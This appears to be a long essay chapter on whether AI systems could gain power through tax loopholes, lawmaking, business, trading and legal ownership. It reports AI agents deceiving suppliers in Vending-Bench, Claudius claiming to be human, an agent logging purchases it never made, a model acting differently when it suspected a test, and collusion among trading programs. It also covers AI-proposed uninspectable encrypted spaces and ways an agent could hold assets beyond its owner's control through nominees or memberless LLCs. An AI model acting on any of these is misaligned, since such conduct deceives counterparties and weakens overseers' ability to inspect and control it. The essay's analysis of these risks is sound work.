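AI may gain the most from finding gaps in the rules. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, explains why in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He treats a tax code as a program that takes a year's financial facts and calculates the tax owed. Like any long program, it has bugs, and those that let people pay less than lawmakers intended are loopholes. Schneier puts American tax law at about 2,600 pages, or 70,000 with regulations and rulings. Many of the bugs come from interactions between different parts, so nobody will find them by reading one part at a time.

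Suppose a company in country A makes £10 million a year from a patent. Country A taxes profits at 25 percent, so the company owes £2.5 million. Now add three unremarkable rules:

- Country A lets companies deduct the royalties they pay, and taxes a foreign subsidiary only if it is registered in A.
- Country B taxes only companies that are managed from B.
- Country C does not tax companies.

The company registers a subsidiary in B, has the subsidiary's directors meet in C, and transfers the patent to the subsidiary. It pays the subsidiary £9 million a year for the right to use the patent. Country A taxes the remaining £1 million and collects £250,000, while B and C collect nothing. Before the costs of the subsidiary and any tax on moving the patent, the company saves £2.25 million a year. Each step is lawful, but no legislature decided that the £9 million should go untaxed. It goes untaxed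 because A taxes companies based on where they are registered, while B taxes them based on where they are managed.

A computer could find this plan without understanding why anyone would want it:

1. Write each rule as a condition with a result, such as "if a company is managed from B, then B taxes it".
2. List the lawful actions, such as registering a subsidiary or licensing a patent.
3. Combine the actions into plans and calculate the tax under each one.
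4. Keep the plans that earn the same income but pay much less tax.
5. Test those against whatever the model left out, including penalties and court decisions.

With 20 possible actions, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, five-step plans. A program that checks a thousand plans per second would finish in under an hour. Checking every eight-step plan would take most of a year, so a practical system has to concentrate on promising plans. If country A banned deductions for royalties paid to B, the program could run again and look for a route through a fourth country.

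### Searching for tax shelters

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, translated selected company and tax rules from several countries into code and let a program create subsidiaries and license or transfer patents. They compared plans that earned the same revenue in the same four countries. After-tax profits fell into distinct groups, though they should have been about the same if the law treated equivalent businesses alike. The most profitable group used two provisions of Dutch tax law unusually often. A second program extracted the pattern, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it on to others.

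The example above is a simplified version of the Irish half of the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, a scheme companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. The program rediscovered it from rules that the researchers had selected with that scheme in mind, which is far easier than finding an unknown scheme in the whole of tax law. Fratrič and colleagues named translating rules into code as the main obstacle. Han and colleagues have since overcome it for American tax forms, but officials write those forms for ordinary taxpayers and settle many of the difficult questions first, while loopholes tend to be in the statutes behind the forms.

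Language models can also work directly from the statutes. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known American tax schemes, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct. They gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and the models had to devise the steps. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of those from Claude 3.5.

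One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a shared investment fund and a pair of bets in which one loses exactly what the other gains. Suppose, for illustration, that one bet loses $100, the other gains $100, and the taxpayer owns 90 percent of the fund. The fund first closes the losing bet, which gives the taxpayer a $90 loss to report. Other investors then put in money until the taxpayer's share falls to 10 percent. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, which gives the taxpayer a gain of only $10. The taxpayer reports a net loss of $80, although the two bets together lost nothing. Congress had restricted such pairs of bets, but the scheme avoids the restriction by closing both within one tax year.

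The models were much worse at telling good schemes from bad ones. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 known schemes so that it clearly failed. Claude 4 still classified 20 of the altered schemes as potentially viable, and o3 classified 12 that way. This limits the models' usefulness, because a firm that generates ten thousand schemes, a third of which work, may have to pay experts over $1,000 an hour to find out which ones work. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are better evidence that AI can invent a tax shelter than of how often it would succeed now.

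### Writing new law

Premise 3 says that AI will not only exploit gaps in existing rules but also write new rules that others accept. This has already happened on a small scale. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, later revealed that ChatGPT had written the text. He had chosen the aim himself, but his colleagues did not know when they voted that an AI had drafted the ordinance.

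The United Arab Emirates has much larger plans. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to draft laws. The system would connect the country's laws with court judgments and data on public services, track what each law did in practice, and suggest amendments. The government forecast that this would speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent. Two months later it announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an adviser from January 2026. People still have to issue the laws, but whoever writes the first draft decides a good deal of what ends up in them, particularly if ministers are in a hurry and no opposition party goes through the text line by line.

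*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examines rules that AI agents drafted for AI agents, and matches them with human laws. One clause, which resembles a tax, would have every agent give a small share of its idle computing power to a common pool. Another would give each AI an encrypted space of its own, with keys "managed solely by the AI". The closest human equivalent is the privacy of the home. If a legislature adopted this second clause, AI systems would be much harder to inspect. The paper presents such clauses as proposals that human regulators can accept, change or refuse.

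AI could also change what the law means in practice without changing its text. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) predicts that officials may eventually let AI agents decide which laws to enforce, and against whom. A speed limit is in effect a different rule when cameras enforce it against every driver than when a police officer enforces it twice a week.

Lobbying is the usual way for outsiders to influence legislation, and parts of it are easy to automate. An AI agent can read every bill, pick out the ones that affect a client and write to the sponsors. In a 2023 test by John Nay, GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether a bill was relevant to a company about 75 percent of the time. Answering "no" every time would have scored 71 percent, so the model was not yet much use. Writing to legislators was easier. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails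 to American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an earlier model. The response rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students'.

Comments sent in large numbers can lose their influence, though. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received 22 million, and Schneier estimates that perhaps half used stolen identities. New York's attorney general later concluded that about 18 million were fake. Officials who cannot tell real comments from fake ones have good reason to stop counting them and listen to people they know instead. An AI system can write a million letters, but earning a senator's trust over many years would be harder.

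### Is law computable?

In computer science, a problem is computable if some step-by-step procedure gives the right answer in every case. Filling in a tax form comes close to meeting this definition, but much of law does not, because the words of a rule often leave the answer open.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this *open texture*. General words clearly apply to some cases and not clearly to others, and lawmakers can't prevent this because they can't foresee every case. Hart thought that judges have discretion in the unclear cases and make a little new law when they decide them. If he was right, no computer could work out the correct answer beforehand in such cases, because there isn't one until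 the judge decides.

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, believed that even hard cases usually have a right answer, the one that best fits the principles behind the community's law. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with superhuman skill and patience, who could always find it. If Dworkin was right, there would usually be a right answer for a superhuman legal mind to find. But other people would still disagree about whether it had found it, and someone would need the authority to settle the disagreement, which Hercules gets from his position as a judge rather than from his skill.

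Language models can read a vague clause and argue either side of it without first turning it into code. In 2021, Schneier reasonably expected ambiguity to hold AI back because ambiguous rules are hard to code. Language models also don't need a single right answer if they can estimate what a court is likely to do. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that lawyers' main work is making such predictions. So legal skill can be very valuable even where law isn't computable, provided that judges are fairly predictable.

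Lawmakers and courts sometimes make rules vague on purpose, to catch schemes that obey the letter of the law. In 1928 an American, Evelyn Gregory, wanted to take shares from her company without paying the tax due on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it, and closed it six days later so that the shares passed to her. Every step matched the statute on company reorganisations. The Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the second company had no business purpose. Congress wrote a version of this requirement into the tax code in 2010. The United Kingdom has had a *general anti-avoidance rule* since 2013, which applies to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

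Such a rule would threaten the patent scheme, since a court could ask what the subsidiary in B does apart from save tax. It would also make an automated search harder, because a program can check whether a company is registered in B much more easily than it can predict whether a judge will find its purpose convincing. But if the company opened a real office in B and hired researchers for £1 million a year, it would have a business purpose to point to and would still save £1.25 million. Anti-avoidance rules make schemes more expensive and riskier, which stops many of them but not all.

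### Opponents with the same tools

Even a brilliant legal argument wins nothing until a court or an official accepts it, and, as Pistor argues, the ruling then depends on the state's power to enforce it. Governments can also use AI. In 2023 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, said it was opening audits of 75 of the largest partnerships, selected with the help of AI. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 of their schemes with IRS researchers and published only five. Fratrič and colleagues want governments to test every new law for loopholes, as software companies test for bugs before a release. Governments have an advantage here because they can run the search before the law takes effect.

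A little arithmetic shows how much the authority's use of AI could matter. Let *S* be the tax a scheme saves, *a* the probability that the authority examines it, *b* the probability that a court then rejects it, and *k* the penalty as a share of the tax. Before fees, the expected gain is

*S* × (1 − *ab*(1 + *k*)).

If a court would reject a weak tax scheme 80 percent of the time, the penalty is 40 percent of the tax, and the authority examines one return in ten, the scheme's expected gain is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8 × 1.4), or about 89 percent of the tax, even though it would probably fail in court. For this reason, Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish between a *correct* scheme, which would survive in court, and a *viable* one, which is arguable enough to escape penalties if the taxpayer discloses it. If AI lets the authority examine nine returns in ten, the weak scheme's expected gain falls slightly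 below zero without any change in the law. At that rate, a strong scheme, which courts would reject only 20 percent of the time, would still be worth about 75 percent of the tax.

Better AI on both sides would probably eliminate many weak legal schemes and leave the strong ones. That would make it harder for AI to win by producing masses of plausible legal text, but it would do less to stop a system that finds arguments judges accept.

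Human courts are also less of a barrier if their staff rely on AI. In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings with serious errors, and later said their staff had used AI to draft them. Some of Harari's sources described little checking of AI-selected targets in Gaza. If judges signed AI drafts with as little checking, AI systems could be writing both the arguments and the decisions.

### When the correction comes too late

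Correct rulings also take time. Schneier argues that societies designed their methods of closing loopholes to deal with human opponents, who find loopholes slowly. He doubts that any government could deal with hundreds of new tax loopholes at once, let alone thousands. Suppose advisers find 15 loopholes a year and the legislature can close 20, so the law keeps up. If AI raises discoveries to 200 and closures to 60, the number of open loopholes grows by 140 a year.

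Governments can be quick when a fix needs no new statute. When Congress capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018, some people tried to pay their 2018 bills early, and the IRS ruled before the end of 2017 that this usually would not work. Changing a statute takes longer. A drafting mistake in the same 2017 law gave some bereaved military families surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but Congress still took two years, until December 2019, to repeal the provision. (Schneier's essay incorrectly describes it as unfixed in 2021.) The Double Irish had well-paid defenders and lasted much longer. Ireland closed it to new companies in 2015 and gave existing users until the end of 2020.

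A legal scheme may also make its inventors rich before a court strikes it down, as Pistor pointed out. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) describes how technology companies "invest first, get approval later". AI developers copied enormous numbers of books and web pages before courts had decided whether this was legal. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors over pirated books, but it kept its models and the business it had built on them.

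Veitch goes further and argues that autonomous AI is escaping the law altogether. AI systems are not legal persons, so in his view it is a category mistake to call their decisions legal or illegal. This seems too strong, because a dog is not a legal person either, yet courts can hold its owner responsible for a bite. His more practical point is that governments and companies are building AI into their basic functions, which makes it harder to withdraw. Perhaps no court would want to enforce a ruling against a system that runs half a country's payments.

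Producing legal work in volume is more effective for small claims than for tax schemes. Courts can reject a whole family of schemes at once, as the Supreme Court did with Gregory's. If an AI system produces a thousand variations on one idea, a single judgment may defeat them all, and the tax authority can often reopen earlier years and collect the unpaid tax. Each small claim, by contrast, depends on its own facts and is hardly worth anybody's time. According to Schneier, DoNotPay, an automated service for contesting parking tickets, had helped drivers overturn hundreds of thousands of them in cities such as London and New York. A council that spends £80 answering an appeal against a £70 fine loses money even if it wins.

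## Whether financial skill would let AI systems accumulate wealth

Premise 4 is that AI will surpass humans in finance, by managing money and risk better and by inventing financial products that others buy. Running a business, investing and inventing such products each need their own evidence, because a good shopkeeper may be a poor investor, and few good investors have invented a new kind of contract. At the end of 2026, AI agents can operate a simple shop, but they have mostly lost money when they had to find customers themselves. Even an AI system that beat every human investor might not get much richer than they are, because high returns tend to shrink as a fortune grows.

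### Running a shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, looked for suppliers, set prices and took orders, while people stocked the fridge. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, although the agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods.

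The shop then improved a good deal. In the second phase described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on newer models and had a customer database, a web browser and a record of what each item had cost. By December 2025, the shop rarely lost money in a week, and Claudius also had machines in New York and London. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them, which made its prices higher and its promises more realistic.

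Giving Claudius a boss, a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash, helped less. Seymour Cash cut discounts by about 80 percent, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, as one would expect from the formula for correlated errors.

Claudius also remained easy to fool. An employee persuaded it, without evidence, that his colleagues had voted for a particular name for the CEO, and it later announced that a staff member had been elected to run the business. When somebody reported shoplifting, it tried to hire the informant as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later talked Claudius into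 giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, doubted that humans could run the machine much better than the AI. The article also describes a less successful test, in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and recognized that a letter was forged, but dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

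### A simulated year in business

Comparing models in a real shop is slow, so Andon Labs also built a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, restocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

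OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the table in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* in September 2026 with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The record had been rising by about $822 a month. *Vending-Bench 2* also cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times the best model's result. If the record kept rising at the same rate, models would need nearly five more years to reach that. The $63,000 is an estimate of what is possible, and nobody has shown that a typical shopkeeper would come close.

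Newer models don't always score higher. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its predecessor. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on that result, says the model suspected throughout that it was taking a test and recalled details from the paper about the test. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its low score may therefore reflect its suspicion more than its business ability.

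Some of the profits came from dishonesty. Andon Labs found that all three of the models it tested in September deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real supplier would stop delivering or sue, so these scores probably overstate what the same behaviour would earn outside the simulation.

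### Finding customers

An AI system running a vending machine for office workers or simulated customers already has its customers. A shop on a city street has to attract passers-by by stocking things they want, and AI systems have done much worse at this.

Andon Market, a store run by an AI agent called Luna, opened in San Francisco in April 2026 with $100,000 and a three-year lease. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Within two weeks of the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had also got the work schedules wrong and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna forecast a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely, and the store did not make one in that time.

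By September only $60,000 was left, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. The shop had used up about $8,000 a month, a rate that would empty the account by the spring of 2027, though part of the early spending presumably went on fittings and stock. A visiting reporter quoted by Slashdot found board games, soap dispensers, random paperbacks and no other customers. He had to order a soda from Luna by telephone, although a clerk was standing in front of him. The clerk, Felix Carson, felt he was almost running the store himself while an AI kept a checklist, but he called Luna a "decent manager" that was flexible about time off.

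In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote itself. Andon Labs' AI-run café in Stockholm makes fewer than ten sales most days, and on many of those days the AI's computing costs match or exceed the takings, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

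These failures might come from the cost of premises and the difficulty of managing people. A test in December 2026 removed both. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three leading models each started five online businesses without human help, with $1,000 and a bank account for each business. The agents chose what to sell, but it had to be something they could deliver within 24 hours and customers could not get by asking a chatbot. They also could not contact strangers directly. All fifteen businesses lost money. The totals below come from the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

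| Model | Sales in all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending very little. The businesses ran for only 77 hours, and many human founders sell nothing in their first three days. But the agents failed to bring in customers even though they could work through the night and create helpers at will. Petersson thinks AI could replace the people at a company like Walmart in about two years. So far, his company's experiments support this more for buying, pricing and record-keeping than for knowing what people want.

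### Beating other investors

Trading looks like a better route to wealth for an AI system than running a business, because an investor needs no customers. Trading skill is hard to test on past prices, because a model's training data may describe how those prices moved. Researchers and companies therefore hold live trading contests.

In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts in a contest called Alpha Arena. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up 22 percent and DeepSeek's model was up 5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31 percent, Grok 4 lost 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57 percent and GPT-5 lost 63 percent. The six lost 28 percent on average. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) followed 21 models for 50 days and found that a high rank as a chatbot did not predict success as a trader.

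These models are old now, and the contests were too short to separate skill from luck. Suppose a trader beats the market by 5 percentage points a year on average, but the margin typically varies by 20 points from year to year. After *T* years, the uncertainty in the trader's average is about 20/√*T* points. It would take (2 × 20/5)², or 64, years for the 5-point advantage to be twice that uncertainty. A 50-point advantage would meet the same standard within eight months, so contests like these can identify only traders who are far better or far worse than the market.

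Trading algorithms could also make money without being especially sophisticated. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which a few traders have better information than everyone else about an asset's value. Each of these traders is a simple learning program that tries different order sizes, scores the results and increasingly chooses the sizes that have been profitable. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have by competing, much as pricing software does at petrol stations.

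Caution makes traders more money, as a small example shows. Two traders know that a share priced at £100 is worth £110. Every thousand shares they buy in total raises the price by £1, and they pay the final price for all of them.

- If they compete, each does best by buying 3,333 shares. The price rises to £106.67, and each makes about £11,100.
- If both hold back and buy 2,500, the price rises only to £105, and each makes £12,500.
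- If one holds back and the other buys 3,750, the greedy one makes about £14,100, so both are tempted to cheat.

Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the programs learned to keep their orders small. In calm markets, an unusual price movement shows that one of them has probably bought too much, and the programs respond by trading aggressively for a while, which makes the large order less profitable. In noisy markets, the programs learn through what the researchers call "artificial stupidity". A program tries a large order, loses money through bad luck, gives large orders a low score and hardly ever tries one again. Because all the programs make this mistake, they all profit at the expense of other investors.

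This evidence comes from simple programs in a simulated market, and financial regulators might detect the pattern in a real one. But it means AI traders as a group could take money from human investors without being better at valuing assets. The law would determine whether the AI systems or the firms that run them owned that money.

### How a CDO hid the risk of mortgages

The third skill is invention, and the best-known warning about it is the *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO), a device that pools debts and sells claims on the pool. In *Nexus*, Harari uses CDOs to argue that finance had already become too complicated for most politicians before AI arrived. They worked roughly like this, with round numbers for illustration:

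1. A bank puts a thousand mortgages into a pool, and investors buy bonds that the borrowers' payments will repay.
2. The bonds come in three slices. The bottom slice bears the first losses, up to 5 percent of the pool. The middle slice bears the next 5 percent. The top slice loses money only if losses exceed 10 percent, so rating agencies give it their best grade, AAA.
3. Cautious investors want the top slice, and the middle one is harder to sell. A bank therefore buys middle slices from a hundred pools around the country and combines them in a CDO.
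4. The CDO has slices of its own. The lower one bears the first 30 percent of losses, and the upper one bears the rest. The agencies rate the upper slice AAA too, although it consists entirely of claims that were not AAA before.

Step 4 would be sound if the hundred pools failed independently. Suppose each middle slice has a 5 percent chance of becoming worthless. If the pools are independent, the chance that more than 30 of the 100 slices become worthless is less than one in a trillion. If they all depend on the same thing, such as house prices across the country, they will survive or fail together, and the chance is 5 percent, even though each slice is no riskier than before.

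The second slicing also made the device extremely sensitive to mortgage losses. If every pool loses 6.5 percent, each middle slice loses 1.5 of its 5 points, or 30 percent, and the CDO's upper slice is still untouched. If every pool loses 10 percent, the upper slice is worth nothing. So a modest error in predicting mortgage losses could wipe out an investment rated among the safest in the world. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that Standard & Poor's told investors AAA-rated CDOs had a 0.12 percent chance of defaulting within five years, but about 28 percent of them defaulted.

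Regulators misjudged the danger partly because they too relied on the ratings. American rules let a bank hold $1.60 of its own capital against $100 of AAA slices, compared with $4 against $100 of ordinary mortgages, which encouraged banks to own the slices. Regulators also believed that selling risk spread it around, and in April 2006 the International Monetary Fund wrote that this had made the financial system more resilient. But many banks had kept large amounts of the top slices, and the insurer AIG had promised to cover losses it could not afford. As late as March 2007, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke thought the trouble in risky mortgages would probably remain contained.

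Few people could have checked CDOs by reading the documents. In a 2009 speech, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England estimated that an investor would have to read more than a billion pages to fully understand a CDO made of other CDOs. Even so, some traders understood CDOs well enough to find the flaw, and they made fortunes by betting against them. Most buyers had little reason to spend months looking for problems, because their CDOs had a rating and offered a good return.

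### Devices that no human understands

The history of CDOs is strong evidence that people would buy the financial devices Harari worries about, even if no human understood them. CDO buyers accepted a rating in place of understanding. Buyers might accept a good record over several years just as readily, and a device that fails only in a crisis can have a perfect record until then.

AI might also make finance easier to understand. A thousand AI agents working for a regulator could perhaps read a billion pages, which is too many for a bank's lawyers. But there is a limit to this. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2011), the computer scientists Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and Rong Ge and the economist Markus Brunnermeier considered a seller who knows which loans are bad and distributes them unevenly among many derivatives. A buyer can read every contract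 and still not find the bad derivatives, because that requires solving a mathematical problem for which computer scientists knew no fast method. The seller doesn't have to solve it, having arranged the loans. If they are right, someone who designs financial products has an advantage over an equally capable inspector.

Central banks have so far worried more about how AI systems trade than about what they might invent. A November 2024 report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, listed the main dangers of AI as dependence on a few suppliers, markets moving together because firms use similar models, cyberattacks, and models whose quality nobody can properly check. It did not include new contracts written by AI. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee came closer to Harari's concern in April 2025, when it warned that trading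 systems might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, or might collude without their managers intending it or knowing.

AI has shown little sign yet of inventing anything as consequential as the CDO. In 2024 Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey, kept posting about a joke religion. An anonymous person made a cryptocurrency based on the religion, and the chatbot promoted it. The currency's market value briefly exceeded $1 billion, then fell by more than 90%. The chatbot supplied a story that others believed, which is what Harari emphasises, but a human created the currency using existing software.

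During Project Vend, the two agents that ran the shop also tried to deal in derivatives. An employee proposed fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, and Seymour Cash readily offered a contract under which the two sides would exchange the difference if the price changed. Anthropic reports that another employee had to point out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Congress passed the ban after two traders cornered the Chicago onion market and ruined many growers. Legislators could prohibit all onion contracts without understanding each one, and they could do the same with financial devices that are too complex to understand. Such a ban would remove any useful devices along with the dangerous ones and, as Harari warned at Davos, might send business to countries that allow them.

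### How long it would take to catch up

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI systems own $10 billion and humans own $500 trillion, which is 50,000 times as much. Both reinvest everything. If AI earns a return of *a* each year and humans earn *h*, they will own equal amounts after

*t* = ln(50,000)/ln((1 + *a*)/(1 + *h*)) years.

If AI earns 15 percent a year and humans earn 4 percent, *t* is about 108 years. If AI earns 50 percent, *t* is about 30 years. The starting amount matters less than one might expect. If AI began with $100 billion instead, the slower case would still take 85 years.

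The calculation is correct, but in the faster case AI would have to gain more than $500 trillion in the year before it caught up. That is as much as humans owned at the start and over four times what the world now produces in a year. Either the economy would be growing faster than it ever has, or humans would be losing wealth to AI, in which case they would not be earning the 4 percent the calculation assumes.

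### Why high returns do not last

The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, has the best record in investing. It uses computers to find small patterns in prices. The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated in 2020 that $100 invested in the fund in 1988, with all profits reinvested and before fees, would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018, a return of 63 percent a year for 31 years. At that rate, the roughly $20 million the fund started with would have grown to about $80 trillion.

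Medallion's actual trading profits over the period were a little over $100 billion. It could not reinvest all of them because its strategies worked only with a limited amount of money. When a fund buys a slightly underpriced share, its order pushes the price up, and a big enough order removes the expected profit. Renaissance therefore kept the fund at around $10 billion in its later years and paid the gains out to investors, who by then were mostly Renaissance employees.

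Jonathan Berk and Richard Green built a model around this problem in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004). In their account, investors notice a skilled manager and hand over more and more money, until the fund is so large that it does no better for them than the market. The manager may be as skilled as ever. Suppose an AI-run fund can beat the market by 10 percentage points on its first dollar, and that every extra $1 billion reduces the advantage by one point. On $*q* billion, its extra profit in billions is

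*q* × (0.10 − 0.01*q*).

A fund of $1 billion makes an extra $90 million a year. That extra amount peaks at $250 million when the fund reaches $5 billion and falls to zero at $10 billion.

Limits on how much money a strategy can absorb would greatly slow AI systems' gains on humans. Suppose AI systems start with $10 billion and humans with $500 trillion. Both earn 4 percent a year, but AI systems also keep $5 billion in a strategy that earns an extra $250 million a year. After *t* years, AI systems own 16.25 × 1.04^*t* − 6.25 billion dollars and humans own 500,000 × 1.04^*t* billion. AI systems' wealth never exceeds about 0.003 percent of humans' wealth. A thousand such strategies, all fully funded from the first day, would raise that limit to 1.25 percent. If the capacity of all thousand strategies also grew with the market, AI systems would match human wealth after about 2,000 years.

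Competition also reduces a successful investor's returns. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) studied 97 patterns that researchers had used to predict share returns. After publication, the returns from exploiting them were 58 percent lower than in the original studies. An AI system that anybody can rent would face the same problem, because its competitors could get the same advice from it. It would need a secret or a long lead over other AI systems, not just more skill than humans.

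### Earning from work and invention

These limits all apply to trading, where one investor's gain from beating the market is another's loss. An AI system could also earn money by producing goods or services. If 300 million copies of an advanced system (in line with the Cold Takes estimate) each earned $10,000 a year after costs, they would make $3 trillion a year, twelve times as much as the thousand trading strategies. This possibility is the best reply to the argument from shrinking returns, and it fits Harari's theory, since most human fortunes have come from businesses that organise other people's work.

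But much depends on the $10,000. If copies are cheap and several companies offer them, the companies will undercut each other until the price of an hour's work is close to the cost of the computing power. Customers then get most of the benefit, and the owners of chips, land and power stations get much of the rest. The Stockholm café is a small example, since its suppliers of computing power often earn more from it than it takes from customers. AI agents would keep large profits only where something protected them from competition, such as a patent, a secret or a network of users who could not easily leave.

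The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, with nearly all the rest going to consumers. Even so, if AI inventions created $100 trillion of value and AI-run companies kept the same share, they would have $2.2 trillion. But the same inventions would also raise the returns on everything people own. If AI systems earned 50 percent a year and humans earned 30 percent because they had invested in the boom, the AI systems would take about 76 years to catch up rather than 30.

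AI systems might not need as much wealth as humans to be powerful. In the illustration, one percent of human wealth is $5 trillion. Human wealth is spread over some eight billion people who rarely act together, and an investor can often control a large company with far less than half of its shares. So a single AI system that controlled $5 trillion could have more influence than any person alive. But if the same money belonged to a million AI-run companies competing for the same customers, nobody could direct all of it.

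## Whether an AI can own property, make contracts and be punished

An AI agent that earns $5 million cannot do much with it if the money belongs to someone else. Premise 5 is that AI can hold and use what it gains, either through the law or by getting around it. As of November 2026, no AI system was a legal person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), so an agent must use somebody else's legal standing or act without any. Under some arrangements, the agent would run a company and benefit from the company's *title* to the money, a claim that courts protect. Other arrangements give the agent only *control*, which means it can move the money until somebody stops it.

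### Through an owner or a hired human

An AI agent that acts for an owner can already do most of what a business needs. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no human looked at the terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. In 2024 Air Canada tried to avoid this kind of responsibility after its chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

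*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concludes that AI does not need personhood to take part in commerce. For premise 5, though, an agent that takes part this way owns nothing. Its owner has title to everything and can close the account at any time. The agent might control the money for years, but only while the owner remained inattentive.

An AI agent with no owner, or one hiding money from its owner, could pay a person, called a nominee, to hold assets for it. The nominee would open a bank account or register a company and follow the agent's instructions. This would give the agent indirect access to courts, banks and property registers. But the agent could not sue a nominee who kept the money, because it is not a legal person.

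Suppose a nominee earns £2,000 a month and expects the arrangement to last five years. The fees come to £120,000, so a nominee who cares only about money has a reason to steal any larger sum. To protect £1 million, the agent could divide it among ten nominees with £100,000 each. Their fees would total £240,000 a year, almost a quarter of the assets, and any of the ten could go to the police. Nominees who lie to a bank about who controls an account may also be committing a crime.

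### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern found a more ambitious route in 2014. It uses the *limited liability company* (LLC), an American type of company whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, under which the LLC must do whatever a particular AI system decides.
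3. The person transfers money or other assets to the LLC.
4. The person resigns, which leaves a company with no members.

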